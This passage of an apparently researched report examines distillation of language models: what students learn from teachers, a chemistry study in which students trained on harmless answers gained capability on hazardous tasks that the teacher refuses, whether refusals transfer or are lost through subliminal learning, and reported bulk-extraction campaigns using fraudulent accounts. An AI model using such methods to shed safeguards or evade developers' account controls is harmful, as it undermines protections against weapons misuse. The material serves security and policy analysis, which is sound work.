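Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model can already reason, because it was trained on trillions of tokens that include a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activates this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 model as its own work, states this more firmly, as a finding from the 1,000 examples. The result fits this explanation well but does not prove it, because nobody knows what a base model could have done with the best possible prompting.

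Other researchers see a real change in how the student works. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted words in the answers of a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The student used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as its teacher did, unlike a model trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper accepts that this is imitation but argues that the teacher's way of reasoning is probably more effective, so the student gains by adopting it. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* examined several models and found that the internal patterns associated with self-correction and other kinds of reasoning differed markedly between distilled models and their base models. This suggests that the training changed more than word choice, although a deep change in style might also produce such differences.

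The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. A habit such as stopping to check a result can change what the model writes next, and therefore its answer, whereas a list or a confident tone does not make a factual answer more accurate. When Muennighoff and colleagues twice stopped their student from ending its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", its AIME score rose from 50.0% to 53.3% and its science score from 57.6% to 59.6%. These gains are small, and the AIME gain amounts to one problem out of 30, but they illustrate how a stylistic habit can improve a model's answers if the model knows enough to find its own mistake.

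The sceptics' evidence is stronger when it goes beyond final scores. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues ask whether small fine-tuned models have mostly learned the expected format, since they become brittle when the input changes. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. It reports a correlation of 0.64 for the teacher models, which generally reasoned longer on problems that people found harder. The students had learned to reason at length but were much worse at matching the length to the difficulty. They still averaged 90% correct answers, so their scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

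### Which abilities transfer best

If a student mostly learns methods for using knowledge it already has, it should come closest to its teacher on tasks where method matters most. The DeepSeek results fit this. DeepSeek built its 32-billion-parameter student on a Qwen model, and the scores Muennighoff and colleagues list for that model's chat version can serve as an approximate starting point. From there, the student closed about 86% of the gap to its teacher on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on the science questions, which demand more factual knowledge. The summary-writing student also closed about 58% of its gap.

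The pattern is less clear for the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters. It reached 86% of the teacher's score on MATH-500 and 47% on the science questions, but only 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench.

Larger students learn contest programming fairly well from their teacher, though percentage scores can understate the remaining gap. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.2% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, and the teacher solved 65.9%. On Codeforces, a site that ranks competitive programmers, DeepSeek rates the student at 1691 and the teacher at 2029. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the teacher would beat the student in about seven out of eight contests.

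There is much less evidence on longer practical work. DeepSeek-R1 itself fixed 49.2% of the problems in a test of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for the company's earlier non-reasoning model. DeepSeek attributes this modest gain to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and it gives no student scores for them. A student has little to gain from a teacher whose advantage is this small. For models that use tools, *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures how closely a distilled agent shares its teacher's vocabulary, templates and way of turning plans into actions. An agent could resemble its teacher in all of these and still complete far fewer tasks.

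### Equal scores and equal reliability

Some near-matches rest on very few problems. AIME has 30, so the s1 student's 56.7% and its teacher's 60.0% are 17 and 18 correct answers. The uncertainty is large even between students trained on 1,000 and 59,000 examples, for which Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% interval from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

The gap between student and teacher also depends on the scoring method. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student solved 70.0% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, about ten points fewer than the teacher. Taking the most common answer from many attempts brought both to 86.7%. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 55.5% to 83.3%, so that student could evidently find most of the answers, but not reliably.

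*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) builds this distinction into training. Before distillation, the teacher and student each answer every problem eight times. If the teacher sometimes succeeds and the student never does, the method labels the problem a knowledge gap. If the student sometimes succeeds, but less often than the teacher, the method labels it a precision gap, which calls for correcting errors without disturbing what already works. Eight attempts make this a rough test, since a student that solves a problem one time in ten would still fail all eight 43% of the time.

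Small differences in accuracy at each step grow over a long task. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and its student 97%, and neither can repair a mistake. A test of single steps would show little difference between them, but over 20 steps in a row the teacher would succeed 82% of the time and the student 54%. Mathematics contests have checkable answers, and a user can run the student many times and take the most common answer, but someone carrying out a long procedure in the real world often can't do this.

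A student may also match its teacher only in the field it was trained on. The clearest example is the 2023 case, in which 6,000 narrow examples closed most of the gap on factual questions, while a much larger general collection made the score worse. The scores for DeepSeek's students and the s1 model cover mathematics, science and programming, and do not establish that these students would match their teachers in law or medicine. This is a serious limitation for a company that wants to sell a general assistant, but it matters less to an adversary who needs help in a single field.

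## Dangerous capability gained from permitted answers, and whether refusals come with it

In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues published the most direct test of what an adversary can gain from permitted answers. In this chemistry experiment, they trained student models only on harmless answers and tested them on tasks that the teacher refuses.

### The experiment

The eight hazardous chemistry tasks came from earlier research at Anthropic, which had built a filtered system specifically to stop users from completing them. For training data, Kaunismaa and colleagues collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 5,000 harmless questions, about 9.7 million tokens. A model first rated each question's subject three times for its possible use in weapons, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped every subject that averaged above 2. A filter that caught all openly dangerous content would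 therefore have let the remaining data through.

They fine-tuned four released models on these answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, each starting from a version that no longer refused anything. For comparison, they also trained each model on 14 million tokens of textbooks and, separately, on a similar set of answers the model had written itself.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered. With W for the score of the weak model before training, S for the score of the strong model without its safeguards and F for the score of the fine-tuned student, it is

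$$\text{PGR} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}$$

If the weak model scores 1, the strong model 5 and the student 2.6, the student has recovered (2.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 40%, of the gap. The figure is above 100% if the student beats the strong model, and negative if training has made the student worse. Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated it for each task on which the strong model clearly outscored the weak one, and averaged the results. The percentage does not measure how good the strong model is, since a weak model scoring 1, a strong model scoring 1.5 and a student scoring 1.2 would also give 40%.

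### What the students gained

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, recovered 24.7%. Fine-tuning on textbooks or the models' own answers led to small gains or made the students worse, so more chemistry text was not enough by itself. But the textbooks only covered high-school and undergraduate material, so they are a rather weak stand-in for everything an adversary could find in public.

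The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B from further experiments that varied the training data. The strong model in the formula is always Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer teacher | 71.1% |
| Harmless answers from the closest permitted field | 33.7% |
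| Harmless answers from a more distant field | 7.4% |
| Openly harmful answers | 50.9% |

The student trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers closed 71.1% of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap to its own teacher may have been much larger. In the invented example above, where the weak model scores 1 and the strong model scores 5, this student would score about 3.8. If the newer teacher scored 7, the student would have recovered only 47% of the gap to that teacher. An adversary cares more about the student's absolute level, though, and that rose with the newer teacher even though the student model stayed the same. On one of the eight tasks, the student recovered about 180% of the gap, which put it well past Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kaunismaa and colleagues found the same trend across successive models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers have released stronger models since, so the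 figures may now understate how much capability a student can gain from harmless answers.

In the 2023 imitation studies, students mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. If the students here had only picked up the teacher's style, answers from the more distant field should have worked about as well as those from the closest field, because the teacher's answers had similar length and formatting in every field. They worked much less well. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this drop somewhat encouraging, because a developer might only need to restrict a narrow range of harmless questions, but working chemists also ask those questions.

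Training on harmless answers instead of openly harmful ones cut the student's gain by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%, so refusals give some protection against distillation. The researchers had removed every harmful example that mentioned a chemical from the eight test tasks, so the students could not just memorise the solutions. Still, harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus taught the student more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On these numbers, using a teacher one generation newer more than made up for what the safeguards withheld.

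Kaunismaa and colleagues also used Anthropic's filtered system as a teacher. It rejected 99.92% of their harmless questions, including very basic ones, so they could not collect the original dataset. A different set of harmless questions yielded 4,035 usable answers, and the student trained on them recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on a conventional set of harmless answers from an unfiltered model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The filter made the system nearly useless for ordinary chemistry but did not reduce what the student could learn.

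A distiller does not need many answers. In a presentation of the study, Kaunismaa and colleagues report a significant gain from about 1,000 examples. On some tasks the student models stopped improving after 500 examples, but on others they were still improving at 10,000.

### How far to trust the scores

These results depend on how well a model can grade long chemical procedures. The earlier Anthropic research used a rubric that counted technical keywords typical of strong models' answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers and found that the rubric lowered the score for only 10.5% of them. They replaced it with a method in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into three or four parts and compares the answer with reference answers on each part. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means that the answer is as good as the references. This method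 caught about half of the planted mistakes, but it still missed many that could ruin a procedure.

Experts in chemical weapons then read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and judged which answer in each pair would help a novice more. The new method matched the experts' choice in 88% of comparisons, the rubric in 75%, and a rule that always preferred the longer answer in 72%. The rubric was therefore hardly better than measuring length, which is a good reason to disregard its more dramatic results, such as a recovered gap of 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The new method did less well at matching how strongly the experts preferred one answer, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for length alone.

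Longer answers alone could have produced the main result. On the task where length mattered most, another 1,000 characters raised Llama's score by about 0.14 points, or roughly 11% of the gap. A student that learned only to write 8,000 characters instead of 4,000 might therefore seem to recover 44% of the gap, more than the 38.8% in the main experiment. To prevent this, Kaunismaa and colleagues steered all models towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded answers that were much longer or shorter. They did this in every experiment except the one on the amount of training data, so that experiment's results are less certain.

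The reference model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also far from perfect. The researchers graded expert-checked procedures from a journal of harmless chemistry, which scored 4.6. On the same questions, Claude's answers scored 2.6 and Llama 3.3 70B's scored 0.8. The journal's questions are harder than the eight hazardous tasks, so the comparison probably exaggerates Claude's weakness. But a student that has closed two fifths of the gap to a model with such flaws may still write instructions that fail.

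The study measures the quality of written instructions. Nobody carried out the procedures, so the results can't show how much more often a person would succeed with them. That person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and one wrong step can spoil the whole procedure.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

The students' pretraining data had included a great deal of chemistry, and they no longer refused any requests. A higher score after training could therefore mean that the teacher supplied knowledge the student lacked, or that training helped the student use what it had already learned. To look for evidence of new knowledge, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked 40 answers to each of four tasks for a correct overall sequence of reactions. On one task, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers with a correct sequence rose from zero to 11% after training. On another,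 it fell from 23% to zero, and on the other two it hardly changed.

The rise to 11% amounts to only four or five answers, and the loss on the other task was larger. New facts therefore seem to explain only part of the improvement. In another test, the researchers included the correct sequence in the question. The trained student generally used it as well as or better than the original model did, which suggests that training had also improved its general ability to work through chemistry problems.

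This distinction affects which defence would help. If harmless answers mainly bring out knowledge already in the student, developers of released models could reduce the danger by removing hazardous knowledge before release. Kaunismaa and colleagues raise this possibility, along with having the teacher's developer verify its customers. If the missing facts come from the teacher, removing them from the student will help much less, because an adversary can restore them with the teacher's answers. The experiment shows signs of both effects but does not measure how much each contributes.

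### Biology and cybersecurity

There appears to be no published replication in biology. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that biology may behave differently because it depends more on knowledge. If their student models mostly learned to apply what they already knew, the gain should be smaller in a field that depends on specific facts. A student model with hazardous biology filtered out of its pretraining data would be an especially useful test, since it would have little prior knowledge of the subject to draw on.

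There is also evidence from cybersecurity, though from experiments with a different design. *CyberForge* (2026) trained students on records of other models' work on security tasks, then tested them on other security tasks. The students improved in all six student-teacher pairings, by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B improved the most, from 58.0% to 72.7%, which was 1.3 points below its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini. By the formula above, it recovered about 92% of the gap. A smaller, 12-billion-parameter student improved from 8.7% to 16.7%.

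*CyberForge* also sorted the problems that each student solved after training by whether the student could solve them before. Every student had moved towards problems that its teacher could solve, which suggests that students gained new ability as well as making better use of what they had. But unlike in the chemistry study, students of every size also improved when they trained on records of their own work. The researchers kept only accepted attempts, so these students were learning from their successes. The 31-billion-parameter student solved ten problems that neither it nor its teacher could solve before.

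A second project, *CyberFactory* (2026), used real software vulnerabilities in the same way and produced a student that solved 58.1% of its test tasks, 28.5 percentage points more than its base model. Both projects trained students on security work itself, so they resemble the chemistry study's condition with openly harmful answers more than its main experiment. A true replication of that experiment would train a student on ordinary programming answers and test it on attacks that the teacher refuses to help with. OpenAI has also studied how cyber skills transfer to a student, but that work bears mainly on whether developers should withhold a model's reasoning.

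### What happens to refusals

Kaunismaa and colleagues could not tell whether their student models picked up Claude's tendency to refuse, because the students were built never to refuse and the training data contained no refusals. Other researchers have studied this question in several ways.

A student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) added them deliberately, using a teacher adjusted to refuse nearly everything, even harmless instructions. The students adopted its safety behaviour but still answered harmless requests. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a small distilled reasoning model trained on another model's safety data improved by 14.3 points on a combined measure of harmful behaviour. When the two models swapped roles, the new student's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

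Such attempts can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on a teacher's responses meant to make them safer. Much of the damage came from borderline examples, and removing them reduced or reversed it. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers. The teacher's final answers were safe, but the reasoning before them often contained risky patterns, such as overlooking the danger at first. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data. Even developers who want to pass on caution have to choose their examples carefully.

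An adversary wants a student that doesn't refuse, and can delete any refusals from the training data. But the student might still learn caution from answers to harmless questions. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student based on Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. The student then gave unsafe responses to 86% of 50 harmful medical requests, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the student's base model without this training.

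So the student was no more cautious than its base model and less cautious than its teacher. But this is weak evidence about whether a well-protected teacher's refusals would carry over, because the teacher, Meditron, itself gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the requests. Jahan and Sun also did not compare their student with one trained on harmless medical text from another source, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this teacher from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

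*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more careful comparison. Both the students and their larger teachers had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then trained the students on harmless instructions, using the teachers' full probabilities. On one safety test, the Llama student's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 12% to 40%. On another, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16% to 51%. When the researchers instead trained the Gemma student on the dataset's own reference answers, without a teacher, its rate rose to 53%. The Gemma student evidently became less cautious because of further training on harmless material, and the teacher had little to do with it.

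The training format made a large difference. The figures above are for students trained with the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's. When trained without these markers, the Gemma student complied with only 19% of harmful requests and the Llama student with 30%. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but their own results are less clear. In the two families where they varied the teacher's and student's formats separately, compliance was higher when the two formats matched than when they differed, with one small exception.

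Distillation does not always do this much damage. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six students of DeepSeek-R1 with their base models and found declines of 1.29% and 4.93% on two measures of refusal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary chat models, but they agreed with stereotypes more often and were slightly more toxic on harmless prompts. These results vary too much to show that distillation generally destroys safety behaviour, but they give a developer little reason to expect that a student trained on harmless answers will inherit the teacher's refusals.

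### Subliminal learning

Research showing that a model can pass on traits that are invisible in its outputs seems to contradict this. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers prompt a teacher model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now sometimes answers "cat". According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect with computer code and reasoning traces.

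Their explanation relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version works as follows. Call these starting weights θ₀, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the outputs of the two models then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

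$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\mathsf T} J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's in general, including the change that produced the love of cats. If the student started from different weights, the same change in outputs would correspond to a different change in its weights, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

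Experiments mostly agree with the theory, but shared weights are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured particular animals, and compared them with students trained on numbers from unbiased teachers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had the same design but different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When teacher and student came from different model families, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

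Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights. Ordinary text may carry traits between unrelated models better than numbers do, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites one group that managed such a transfer with text.

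König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question of refusals, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals to varying degrees, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless questions and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. With the strongest weakening, the Llama 2 teacher gave unsafe responses to 97% of harmful requests and its student to 33%, compared with 2% for a student of the unmodified teacher. For Qwen 2.5, the figures were 92% for the teacher, 60% for its student and 6% for the comparison student. The students took on roughly a third of the teacher's change with Llama and three fifths with Qwen, although the answers they were trained on contained nothing harmful. The Llama result is somewhat uncertain because almost a fifth of that teacher's outputs were incoherent. With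 a milder intervention that kept nearly all outputs coherent, the Llama student took on a quarter of the change.

In this case a lack of caution passed to the student through harmless answers. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of refusal rarely passed through text. They trained teachers to refuse prompts containing certain trigger words and to behave normally otherwise, and the teachers refused at least 99% of the triggered prompts. Students trained on the teachers' text, without any triggered examples, refused at most 3%. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%.

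The same study tested whether knowledge passes through text. The researchers trained teachers on questions from a science benchmark and then had them answer unrelated instructions. The students' average score on the benchmark rose from 26% to 31%, whether they learned from the teachers' text or from their probabilities. The benchmark has 198 questions, so this is only about ten more correct answers. In a check on the smallest student, the same kind of text from a teacher that had not seen the benchmark produced no improvement. Text therefore passed on some knowledge, though it passed on almost none of the refusals.

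Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad change in a teacher affects its wording in many places, whereas a conditional rule affects it only when the condition is met. This would also explain the result of König and colleagues, whose intervention altered the teacher's internal state while it answered every question, harmless or not. Ordinary refusals probably fall between these cases, because they depend on the request, as triggered refusals do, but the training that produces them also affects a model's general tone and caution. None of these studies tested whether a student with no refusals regains them from the harmless answers of a carefully trained teacher.

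Hidden transfer is weakest for an adversary who distills a hosted model like Claude, because he sees only text and his student comes from a different model family, since outsiders do not have Claude's starting weights. Someone who distills a released model can record its full output probabilities and may choose a student from the same family, so more of the teacher's refusals could transfer to the student. He could then remove them with a few steps of fine-tuning.

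## Distillation campaigns against hosted models and the control of accounts

The developer of a hosted model sees every request and can refuse to serve a customer. Since 2024, American developers have reported many attempts to collect their models' answers in bulk, and they attribute most of these attempts to Chinese AI companies. Those companies seem to want competitive products more than weapons, but their campaigns are the best evidence so far of how well a developer can control who distills its model.

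### The reported campaigns

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. The two companies blocked the accounts, which may have been linked to DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

Three developers made accusations of distillation within two weeks in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind third-party services. Google reported a campaign against Gemini but named no company; TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* puts the campaign at more than 100,000 prompts. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted over 16 million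 exchanges (a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

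| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
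| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The September report names the other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime, without giving a count. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work and kept exchanges for training. Some of those customers had entered passwords and confidential documents.

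OpenAI described a smaller operation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The operation began at low volume on 1 July and targeted the models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. It then traced similar prompts to a group of more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

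In a US government advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### How strong the evidence is

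Anthropic based its February claims on network addresses, request metadata and similar traces. It traced the metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's product plans. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because the records are private. OpenAI has published less. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the company did not disclose how often the attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot.

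The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for the US limits on chip exports that it supports. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both say that Moonshot tried to recover hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026, and they describe similar methods. This makes a mistake by one of them less likely, although the two companies exchange information, so their accounts are not fully independent.

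China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry also called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The ministry's statement defends distillation in general but does not address the specific accounts or traffic. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

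The Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. In the fuller text carried by Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry claims that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, but it names no company. In at least one clear example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained a student model on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but Alibaba had released that model under a licence that allows this. Anthropic forbids distillation of Claude and does not sell access to it in China. The ministry also objects to such geographic restrictions as unfair terms that dominant companies impose. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a developer may set these terms, and better evidence of who sent which requests would not settle it.

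The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but at least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had released both. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the first of the later American models, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. Three others (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) appeared in August and September, after the period that the agencies give. The agencies may have had in mind some of the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published during 2025, but they themselves date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time, but the list is poor evidence of how it trained the original R1.

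The list of Moonshot's teacher models is flawed in a different way, because it includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI has published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to use it.

### How much the students gained

None of the public evidence shows how much of any student's ability came from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A count of requests does not measure what the answers added to a model, or even how many became training examples. For example, Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in a ten-day period to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up data it had already collected. On the other hand, the counts leave out any conversations that a company bought from someone else.

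Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same student with and without the teacher's answers, which only the accused companies could do with their own data. Published experiments suggest that the contribution could be large, since DeepSeek's own students improved greatly after training on 800,000 samples from R1. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first claim against DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, and some were grading tasks. The 151 million exchanges alleged against Alibaba would be more than enough. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but this doesn't show how much the accused companies gained.

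Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the July campaign against OpenAI helped to train Kimi K3, but most of the answers came too late for that model. Moonshot released it on 16 July, eight days before the large spike in requests.

In an April 2026 memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation. A student model keeps what it has already learned when its access to the teacher ends. But his prediction could eventually help to settle the question, because if these companies depend on distillation as heavily as the agencies claim, their next models should fall behind once developers cut them off.

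### What the answers cost

Anthropic has not published what the campaigns cost, but a rough calculation shows the scale. Assume that each of the 16 million answers in the February claim was 2,000 tokens long, and that the distiller paid $20 per million tokens:

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$640{,}000$$

That is 4 cents an answer. The real bill could have been higher, because the calculation leaves out the text of the requests, and a long programming task can take far more than 2,000 tokens. Newer models can also cost more. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model, which would raise the total to $1.6 million. The bill could also have been lower, since the agencies say the companies saved money by sharing bulk subscriptions among developers,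 and Anthropic says stolen cards paid for some accounts.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Under the same assumptions, each answer costs 4 cents, so DeepSeek would have needed 140 million answers to double that figure. The only campaign on that scale in Anthropic's reports is Alibaba's. The agencies' claim is more convincing if "true cost" means what American developers spent on building the teacher models.

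Price is hardly an obstacle for someone who wants help in only one field. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 9.7 million tokens of Claude's answers, which would cost $194 at $20 per million tokens.

### Identity checks and traffic analysis

A distiller who sends millions of requests needs many accounts, so developers try to make accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters used most. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs that they are reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail to do so. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

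Identity checks catch people who open accounts in bulk under invented names, but not a genuine customer who passes the model's answers on or a thief who uses a real company's stolen credentials. Honest users lose some privacy, and the checks are hardest on those with little evidence to offer, such as students and new companies. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but a distiller may collect many answers before its account looks suspicious.

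Developers also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations of this prompt from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a dataset, though a single request would be unremarkable. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest.

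Request volume alone is an unreliable sign of distillation. The Alibaba campaign averaged over 800 exchanges per account per day at its peak, but the figures in Anthropic's June letter work out to about 26, which a busy programmer might send. In the July campaign against OpenAI, users averaged about four requests each over two days, and OpenAI identified them by the pattern of their prompts. Some honest customers also look much like distillers. A company that uses a model to sort a million customer complaints sends repetitive requests in bulk, and so does a researcher who runs a benchmark.

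Even an accurate detector can flag many honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 50,000 others. More than two thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users, which is a good reason to investigate before banning anyone. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to a particular organisation instead of judging proxy accounts one at a time.

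### Bans and shared warnings

Banning an account stops its future requests, but the distiller keeps the answers he already has and may have other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Many such accounts belong to services that resell access to American models in places where the developers do not offer it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. A ban on the whole network therefore cuts off those customers too.

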